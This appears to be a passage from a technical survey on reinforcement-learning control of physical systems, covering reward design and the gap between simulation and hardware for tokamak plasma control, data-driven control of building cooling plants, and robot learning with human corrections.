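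This is an ordinary weighted average if $\alpha$ is zero, but the result is close to the lowest score if $\alpha$ is strongly negative. For example, with $\alpha = -5$ and equal weights, a score of 0.9 for the plasma current and 0.29 for the shape, which has an error of 1.5 cm, give a reward of 0.32, although the average score is 0.60. Reducing the shape error to 1 cm raises the reward to 0.52.

Controlling the current perfectly instead would lower the reward slightly, to 0.31, because the formula would then put even more weight on the shape. Whatever the weights, raising a score lowers the combined reward if that score is already more than $1/|\alpha|$, here 0.2, above the combined reward. The effect is small, but a designer who expects every improvement to raise the reward should know about it.

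In *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development*, Adishchev, Nurgaliev and colleagues (2026) chose a reward of this type for a simulated tokamak because, unlike a plain weighted sum, it makes the policy bring all the scores up to a similar level.

In simulation, the narrow thresholds reduced the average shape error from 0.57 to 0.20 cm over five training runs when the task was to hold a plasma steady. They worked badly for a harder task, the *snowflake*, in which the policy has to bring two X-points close together. (An X-point is a place where the magnetic field in the plane of the cross-section vanishes, so that the plasma's boundary can cross itself.) Training from scratch with narrow X-point thresholds raised the average position error of the X-points from 0.67 to 1.20 cm. Training first with the original thresholds and then with the narrow ones reduced it to 0.29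 cm.

Tracey and colleagues also tried tightening the thresholds gradually, much as Knox and colleagues had proposed for collision penalties. On the steady plasma, this gave no significant improvement over the original reward. They suspect that the learner's value estimates couldn't keep up with the changing reward.

### Using the reward to patch the simulator

A reward can also keep a policy away from states that the simulator models badly. Degrave and colleagues call this *learned-region avoidance*. They lower the reward in those states, or end the run there with a large penalty.

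TCV's power supplies can get stuck. If a coil's current changes direction while the commanded voltage is too low, the supply may deliver no current for some time. The simulated power supplies had delays and voltage offsets but didn't get stuck, so Degrave and colleagues added a reward term that penalized coil currents near zero. The policy learned to raise the voltage when a current changed direction, which avoided the fault on the machine.

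The objective discourages coil currents near zero only because the model of the power supplies is incomplete. With a better model, the designers could probably have left this term out. Like the pessimism penalties for learned models, it steers the controller away from states where the model is unreliable. But people choose which states to avoid, so the term can protect only against faults they already know about.

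### More accurate in simulation, less accurate on the machine

Tracey and colleagues then tested the narrow reward on TCV, where each policy had to hold the plasma's current and shape constant for one second. They compared a policy from before their work, a new baseline trained with their updated software, and a policy trained with both the updated software and the narrow reward. The table gives the average shape error in centimetres.

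| Policy | Simulation | TCV hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Previous | 0.688 | 1.209 |
| Updated baseline | 0.350 | 0.698 |
| Updated, with reshaped reward | 0.178 | 0.863 |

The reshaped reward halved the error in simulation, but the error on the machine was 24% higher than the updated baseline's.

Tracey and colleagues suggest that the plasma's resistivity caused the error. During the discharge, it was near the edge of the range simulated in training, and the policy with the reshaped reward may have been less robust to this. A more resistive plasma needs a stronger push from the coils to sustain its current, so the coil currents move further from their simulated values over time. This fits the recorded error, which started small and grew. It also resembles Doyle's example, where the controllers closest to the optimum tolerated the smallest errors in the model. But the explanation remains a hypothesis,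 since the paper reports no test that varied the resistivity alone.

The evidence that the new reward made things worse is weak. Each policy ran in only one discharge, and the two errors differ by less than 2 mm. According to Degrave and colleagues, the software that reconstructs the plasma's boundary typically agrees with camera images only to within about 1 cm. If the reconstruction error is the same every time, the comparison is still fair, but one pair of discharges can't show whether it is. It is much clearer that the large gain in simulation did not appear on the machine.

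The first two rows are also evidence that the objective and the model were not the only limits on performance. Tracey and colleagues credit the updated training software with the 42% drop in hardware error from the first row to the second. Better training improved results on the machine while the simulated error was still large.

The results for reward design were more favourable with the snowflake configuration. The X-point error fell from 3.46 cm with an older policy to 0.27 cm with the reshaped reward in simulation, and from 3.66 to 1.74 cm on TCV. The older policy predated the new training software, so the reward may not account for all of the improvement. The plasma began to oscillate vertically 0.58 seconds after the handover and disrupted. The error figure covers only the time before that.

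Tracey and colleagues concluded that the gap between simulation and hardware was close to outweighing any further gains in simulation. They recommended more realistic variation of the plasma's parameters, better real-time information for the policy, and fine-tuning on experimental data.

### Changing the model on DIII-D

Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025) applied learned magnetic control to DIII-D, a larger tokamak in San Diego. Their policy commanded 18 shaping coils 4,000 times a second. They used the same type of reward, with thresholds of 0 and 8 cm and $\alpha = -5$. They trained two generations of controllers, which differed in how the simulator treated the plasma's pressure.

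The first generation of controllers trained on simulated plasmas that started at a random temperature and then cooled, because the simulator left out external heating. On the real machine, particle beams keep heating the plasma. The controllers held the plasma, but errors in its shape grew as the pressure rose, and in one discharge its outer edge moved much closer to the wall.

For the second generation, the team took temperature and density profiles from real discharges, multiplied them by a random factor and kept them constant throughout each run. This let the policy train at high pressure for a whole run. On hardware, these controllers kept the overall shape error within 1.5 cm and the plasma's centre within 1 cm of its target. Changes in heating power no longer visibly moved the centre or the X-point.

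This is close to an experiment that would test the bottleneck claim, in which the model improves while the algorithm and the reward stay fixed. It isn't a clean test, because the second generation also learned from different reference discharges and from more starting states (2,230, compared with 119 and 1,898 for the two earlier controllers).

Subbotin and colleagues attribute most of the remaining error to the model too. The X-point was typically about 4 cm off vertically but only 0.4 cm horizontally. Its height depends on how the current is distributed near the plasma's edge, which the training procedure didn't control.

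These controllers each held one fixed shape. Sorokin, Stokolesov and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Plasma Shape Control with Arbitrary Sensor Subsets*, trained a single policy on 120 shapes, with a new target every quarter of a second. In simulation, its average error was 2.01 cm on a shape outside its training set. On DIII-D, it changed the plasma's shape twice, and the team judged the results only qualitatively.

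### Millimetre tracking on EXL-50U

EXL-50U is a *spherical tokamak*, a more compact design, run by the Chinese company ENN. In one series of 251 discharges, 38% ended in disruptions, and 77% of those happened because the plasma drifted up or down. In *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak*, Xing, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to prevent this drift.

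The policy's reward at each step is the reduction in the plasma's distance from the midplane since the last step, $|Z_{t-1}| - |Z_t|$. Without discounting, these rewards would add up to the starting distance minus the final distance, as potential-based bonuses do, so the policy could let the plasma wander in between without lowering its total reward. A discount factor below 1 raises the total when the plasma stays close to the midplane.

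To make the simulator reproduce recorded discharges, Xing and colleagues multiplied its predicted position by 2.6 for one discharge and 2.3 for another, and added noise. They designed the LQR controller and trained the policy on one simulated discharge, then compared both with the existing PID controller on another. On a measure of total error that gives later errors more weight, the PID controller scored 6.7, the LQR controller 96 and the policy 14. When the LQR controller and the policy also received the accumulated past error, their scores fell to 9.2 and 3.1. In earlier simulations, Tracey and colleagues had similarly reduced a persistent error in the plasma current by giving the policy the average past error.

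On the real machine, the policy kept the plasma stable in more than ten discharges. For seven of them, Xing and colleagues compared the last 100 milliseconds under the PID controller with the first 100 under the policy. Both typically had average errors of 1 to 5 mm, and the policy used less coil voltage in all seven. The reward has no voltage term, so this saving is a by-product. The policy always ran second, so part of the saving could be due to the plasma becoming easier to hold at that stage of the discharge.

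In one discharge, the policy stayed in control while operators ramped the plasma current down. The position drifted and the oscillations grew, which Xing and colleagues attribute to a mismatch between the model and the changing plasma.

In a second EXL-50U experiment, Guo, Chen and colleagues trained a policy to control the plasma's current as well as its position (*State-Space model-enabled Reinforcement Learning for magnetic configuration control on EXL-50U*, 2026). Both teams used simulators that treat the plasma as a rigid conductor, which can move but can't change shape. Guo and colleagues' simulator reproduced the plasma's current and radial position well in a recorded discharge, but its vertical position less accurately. On the machine, the policy helped to hold the current and position for up to 650 milliseconds. It was too slow for the fast coils that stabilise the plasma vertically,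 so a PID controller ran those. A rigid model was adequate in both experiments partly because neither policy had to control the plasma's shape.

### Training on one set of measurements, running on another

Plasma temperature and rotation are harder to control than shape because physics simulators predict them less reliably. In *Dynamics-Informed Adaptive Offline RL for Real-Time Tokamak Plasma Control*, Sonker, Hu and colleagues (2026) therefore fitted a dynamics model to about 16,000 past DIII-D discharges and trained control policies in that model.

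The records came from software that reconstructs smooth profiles after an experiment. During an experiment, the controller gets faster and noisier estimates from other software. An earlier project by some of the same researchers, *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Rotation Profile Control in Tokamaks* (2026), had encountered the same mismatch. Its policy tracked targets well in simulation, but on DIII-D it followed them with a persistent error. The team attributed the large differences between the simulated and real control signals mainly to the different profile sources.

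Sonker and colleagues trained a second network to turn the smooth profiles into realistic real-time estimates, and gave the policy only those estimates as input. In simulated tests with such estimates, this raised the average return for rotation control from −1,032 to −405.

The policy could be tested in only two discharges on DIII-D. Its typical error was 27 km/s for rotation (20% of the average target) and 0.72 keV for electron temperature (52%). The temperature was already rising sharply when the policy took over. No other controller was run for comparison, so the discharges show that the policy can run on the machine but not whether the new method helped there.

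### Swapping the physics without retraining

*Model-resilient multivariable tokamak feedback control using reinforcement learning* (Choi, Nam and Seo, 2026) tested its policy only in simulation because the reactor-scale tokamak ITER isn't yet available. The policy adjusts the plasma current, the heating power and the plasma's elongation to control the stored thermal energy and the *safety factor*, which describes how the magnetic field lines wind around the ring and helps determine stability.

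Choi and colleagues trained the policy with one model of how heat escapes from the plasma, then tested it with two others without retraining. They also changed the density, the conditions near the plasma's edge and the share of the heating beam that the plasma absorbs. The combined error for the two quantities was 3.2% in the training simulator and 5.3% and 4.3% in the altered ones. These figures come from a single trained policy and different sets of targets. All three versions used the same basic simulation software, with no sensor noise and no separate model of how the actuators respond, so the test doesn't show how the policy would handle errors they share.

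The objective caused some of the misses. The reward multiplies a score for energy by a score for the safety factor. The energy score falls to 0.1 at an error of 200 MJ, and the safety factor score falls to 0.1 at an error of 2.0. With targets of 400 MJ and 3.0, a 5% error lowers the energy score by 15% but the safety factor score by only 11%. When the heating and the current had reached their limits and the policy couldn't meet both targets, it usually kept the energy close and let the safety factor drift from its target. This preference came from the two numbers chosen to scale the errors, and nobody had decided that energy mattered more.

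In another test, Choi and colleagues added 50 MJ to the energy reading halfway through a run with a target of 270 MJ. The policy cut the heating and the elongation until the reading was back near the target, which left the plasma's true energy at only about 223 MJ. Choi and colleagues take this response as evidence that the policy responds to measurements instead of replaying memorised commands.

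## What else limits learned control of real systems?

The fusion teams could train in simulators because physicists have good equations for a plasma in a magnetic field. Teams without a usable simulator have trained controllers on the real machine, sometimes with excellent results. If a controller can learn well without a simulator or a carefully weighted reward, something else may be the main limit on learned control.

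### Nine obstacles

*Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester, 2019) lists nine obstacles to using reinforcement learning outside the laboratory. The table sorts them by whether a better objective, better constraints or a better model could remove them.

| Obstacle | Specification problem? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear or conflicting goals | Yes | People have to decide what to reward |
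| Safety limits | Partly | People must state the limits, but the learner must respect them while exploring |
| Delays | Partly | A simulator can include a delay, but the controller still has to cope with it |
| Hidden or changing conditions | Partly | A simulator can include wear, but the machine may have no sensor for it |
| Few trials on the machine | No | Each trial costs time and money |
| Only old logs to learn from | No | The logs may omit useful actions |
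| Many sensors and actions | No | The learner has more possibilities to search |
| Little time to compute an action | No | The controller must keep up with the machine |
| Operators who want explanations | No | People must trust the controller before they use it |

This classification depends on whether a missing simulator counts as a specification problem. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues write that good simulators are rare, so algorithms have to learn from the real machine or its logs. With an accurate simulator, having few trials and only old logs would matter much less.

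They also report that much of the work of deployment goes into formulating the reward. Once a controller improves one measure, people discover others they want to protect. Operators often take safety limits for granted and never state them.

*An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues, 2020) measured the effect of these obstacles by adding them to four simulated tasks. The mild combination included delays of three time steps for actions and sensor readings and ten for rewards, as well as noise and occasional sensor faults. Each change had done little harm alone. The table gives the average scores of D4PG, one of the two algorithms tested.

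| Task | No obstacles | Mild combination | Medium combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a pole on a cart | 860 | 482 | 175 |
| Walking on two legs | 983 | 514 | 75 |
| Walking on four legs | 999 | 788 | 268 |
| Walking as a humanoid | 934 | 103 | 1 |

The policies trained and ran under the same conditions, so the drop can't come from a gap between simulator and plant. Some of the drop is probably unavoidable, because no controller can react to a measurement it hasn't received yet. The rest comes from the algorithm, D4PG, which dates from 2018 and wasn't designed for these conditions.

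### Cooling buildings from operating data

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a learned controller for *chiller plants*, which cool the water that large buildings use to cool their air. A team from DeepMind, Google and the building-controls company Trane ran it at a university and in a building with shops, flats and a clinic. Every five minutes, it chose 12 settings, such as water temperatures and which equipment to run. The reward was the negative of the energy used.

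In three-month trials, the learned controller and Trane's rule-based one ran on alternate days, and the team compared hours with similar weather and cooling demand. The learned controller used 9% less energy at the university and 13% less in the other building. Engineers had already tuned the rule-based controller, so the savings may be larger at a typical plant. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes these as two field experiments, not a broad, lasting rollout.

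The team had no accurate simulator of either plant, so they trained several neural networks on each plant's data to predict its energy use and 24 measurements that had to stay within limits. At each step, the controller considered up to 100,000 permitted actions and discarded those likely to break a limit. It usually chose the remaining action with the lowest predicted energy use, after adding a penalty for disagreement between the networks. The networks were retrained every day.

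At first, the networks ignored the actions, because the old controller followed fixed rules and its logs had little variety. Experts helped the team write a few dozen tests of how the predictions should change, for example when the plant switches off one of two chillers at low demand. To pass the tests, the team reduced the inputs from 176 measurements to 50. They also trained only on data from the learned controller's runs, although they had about ten times as much from the old controller. Some changes that improved the test results made the prediction error worse, which is another case of objective mismatch.

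The reward was simple, but the controller had to respect 59 limits on its actions as well as the 24 on measurements. Facility managers could easily judge whether a situation was acceptable, but they had never had to write down every limit in advance. Some limits conflicted, leaving no permitted action, and others ruled out sensible actions that the old controller took. Luo and colleagues worked with Trane to correct these limits during the trials. They also wrote rules by hand for the number of chillers to run, because that choice has effects for hours and the networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead. The project needed no simulator or reward weighting, but it took a lot of work on the constraints and on checking the learned model.

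### Robots that learn on the hardware

In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained robot arms from camera images with a system called HIL-SERL. The tasks included inserting a memory card into a computer, fitting a timing belt and whipping one block out of a Jenga tower. Most tasks took 1 to 2.5 hours of training on the robot, and the belt took six. The finished policies succeeded in every test trial, usually 100 per task. Policies trained to imitate people averaged a 49.7% success rate, in most cases with the same amount of human help.

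The Jenga task would be very hard to simulate, because a flexible whip moves through the air at high speed and the tower can collapse. The robot learned it in an hour and a quarter, starting from 30 demonstrations.

A classifier that detects success replaced the hand-written reward. For most tasks, people trained it on 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure, which took about five minutes to collect. It was usually more than 95% accurate, and they added examples where it made mistakes. They also recorded 20 to 30 demonstrations and, for most tasks, took over with a hand controller when the robot got stuck. They intervened less as the robot improved, and eventually not at all. Frequent long interventions that ended in success made the learner overestimate the value of its situation.

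Luo and colleagues tested how much the human help contributed on three tasks. Without demonstrations or corrections, HIL-SERL never succeeded. With 200 demonstrations but no corrections, its success rate averaged 49%, while three other reinforcement-learning methods with 200 demonstrations averaged 32% to 57%. The full system, with both demonstrations and corrections, reached 100%. Human help therefore made more difference than the choice among these algorithms.

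HIL-SERL and imitation learning have different objectives, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the algorithm either. Imitation trains a policy to match the operator, even when the operator is slow, while HIL-SERL rewards success and uses a discount factor that makes early success worth more. HIL-SERL's policies took 5.4 seconds per task on average, compared with 9.6 for imitation.

Newer work still relies on people. *ReF-HIL* (2026) aims to use human corrections more efficiently, but it still starts each task with 20 successful demonstrations and uses corrections during training.

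### Large policies that practise

A *vision-language-action model* is a large neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. *π\*0.6: a VLA That Learns From Experience* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes one from the company Physical Intelligence. The model first learned from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on many kinds of robot, then practised particular tasks on real robots. During practice, people labelled each attempt as a success or a failure and sometimes corrected the model.

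The reward has the same form for every task: −1 for each time step, 0 at a successful finish and a large penalty for failure. A second network learns to predict the return from each situation, which roughly corresponds to the number of steps left until success. The policy trains on both good and bad attempts, and each action has a label showing whether its result beat the second network's prediction by a large enough margin. At run time, engineers give the policy the "positive" label so that it produces the kind of action that beat the prediction.

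Practice more than doubled successful completions per hour for espresso and varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. The robot also made espresso for 13 hours straight.

Folding a shirt did not require a separate reward function, but people still had to define a good fold. Much of the objective is now in the rules for labelling attempts as successful. In one experiment, the team wanted to stop the robot from folding shirts with the collar facing down, so they counted an attempt as successful only if the collar faced up.

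The failure penalty also sets how much reliability to give up for speed. Suppose one policy finishes 1,000 steps sooner than another, which is 20 seconds at 50 actions per second, but fails one percentage point more often. The faster policy scores higher unless the penalty exceeds 100,000 points. Designers can check this number the way Knox and colleagues checked collision penalties.

Success rates alone don't show how much human work a policy needed. *Physical AI* (2026), an overview of the field, recommends also reporting the number of physical interactions and safety incidents, and how often people intervened.

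### Why learned controllers don't run ordinary heating

*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, the thesis that contrasts tokamaks with central heating, notes that learners typically need billions of steps of practice to solve hard problems. A cooling plant that acts every five minutes would take about 9,500 years to collect a billion steps, so the practice has to come from a simulator. The thesis therefore attributes the lack of learned controllers in ordinary heating to the high cost of accurate simulators.

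Simulators learned from data might become a cheaper substitute, but the available records are often small and repetitive because existing controllers produced them while doing a job rather than exploring. The thesis contrasts two views of how far learned simulators could improve. Javed and Sutton hold that the world will always be too large and complex to model accurately, while Huh and colleagues expect neural networks to keep converging on a shared statistical model of reality. For now, *Physical AI* recommends learned models for tasks such as comparing candidate policies and predicting risks, but not as a replacement for measurements on the machine.

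The cooling trials are a counterexample to the strongest form of the thesis's argument, because their controller saved energy while collecting only about 10,000 examples a month. It could learn from so little data partly because experts chose its inputs and it looked only minutes ahead. Luo and colleagues also cite a 2018 project that used reinforcement learning to control hot-water tanks and heat pumps in 20 houses, so learned control of ordinary heating does not require a perfect simulator.

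The argument about cost is still persuasive if it includes the rest of the specification. Luo and colleagues say that large-scale use depends on adding new buildings without significant engineering, modelling and problem definition for each one. A large campus may save enough energy to pay for that work, but a single house probably won't. Luo and colleagues avoided building a physics model of each site, but they suggest that simulations of many different buildings could give future controllers useful initial knowledge.

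The thesis proposes ways to improve the learner instead of the simulator. One of its methods learns to control a building with no earlier data, by exploring where its predictions are least certain. The tests used simulated buildings, so they don't show that the method works in a real one. But if learners need less practice, fewer systems will need a simulator.

### The case for algorithms, data and hardware

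Dulac-Arnold and colleagues believe that an algorithm able to handle all nine obstacles would apply to a vast number of real problems, though they also stress working with experts on the reward and the safety limits. Recht reports a related view, that finding a good policy is often easier than fitting a general model of the plant, and points to a discussion by the control theorist Dimitri Bertsekas. The Jenga robot, for example, had to learn one successful stroke of the whip rather than how a whip moves in general.

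There is also good, direct evidence that a better algorithm can still improve performance, from two comparisons that hold the specification nearly fixed. When Dulac-Arnold and colleagues trained policies from logs of the four simulated tasks, D4PG failed on all of them. With the same data and reward, an algorithm designed for learning from logs reached a decent level on two. Giving that algorithm five times as much data made no significant difference, possibly because even the smallest logs were large enough. On real robots, Amin and colleagues report that their training method did significantly better than a version of PPO that used the same robot data. Neither comparison includes a matching test of improving only the reward or the model.

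Other researchers put more weight on data. Silver and Sutton want systems to learn mainly from their own experience, and Amin and colleagues argue that a policy trained only to imitate can at best match its demonstrations. They add that human corrections don't fully solve this, because even experts correct inconsistently and can't easily teach finer qualities such as speed. In HIL-SERL, however, human data raised the success rate from zero to 100%. Such data also helps specify the objective, because a demonstration shows the robot what people want as well as how its arm moves.

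Hardware also limits learned control, and a better reward, model or algorithm can't remove that limit. The cooling controller saved less energy in hot weather and at high demand. Luo and colleagues suggest that the equipment was running near its maximum capacity at those times, which left the controller few useful choices.
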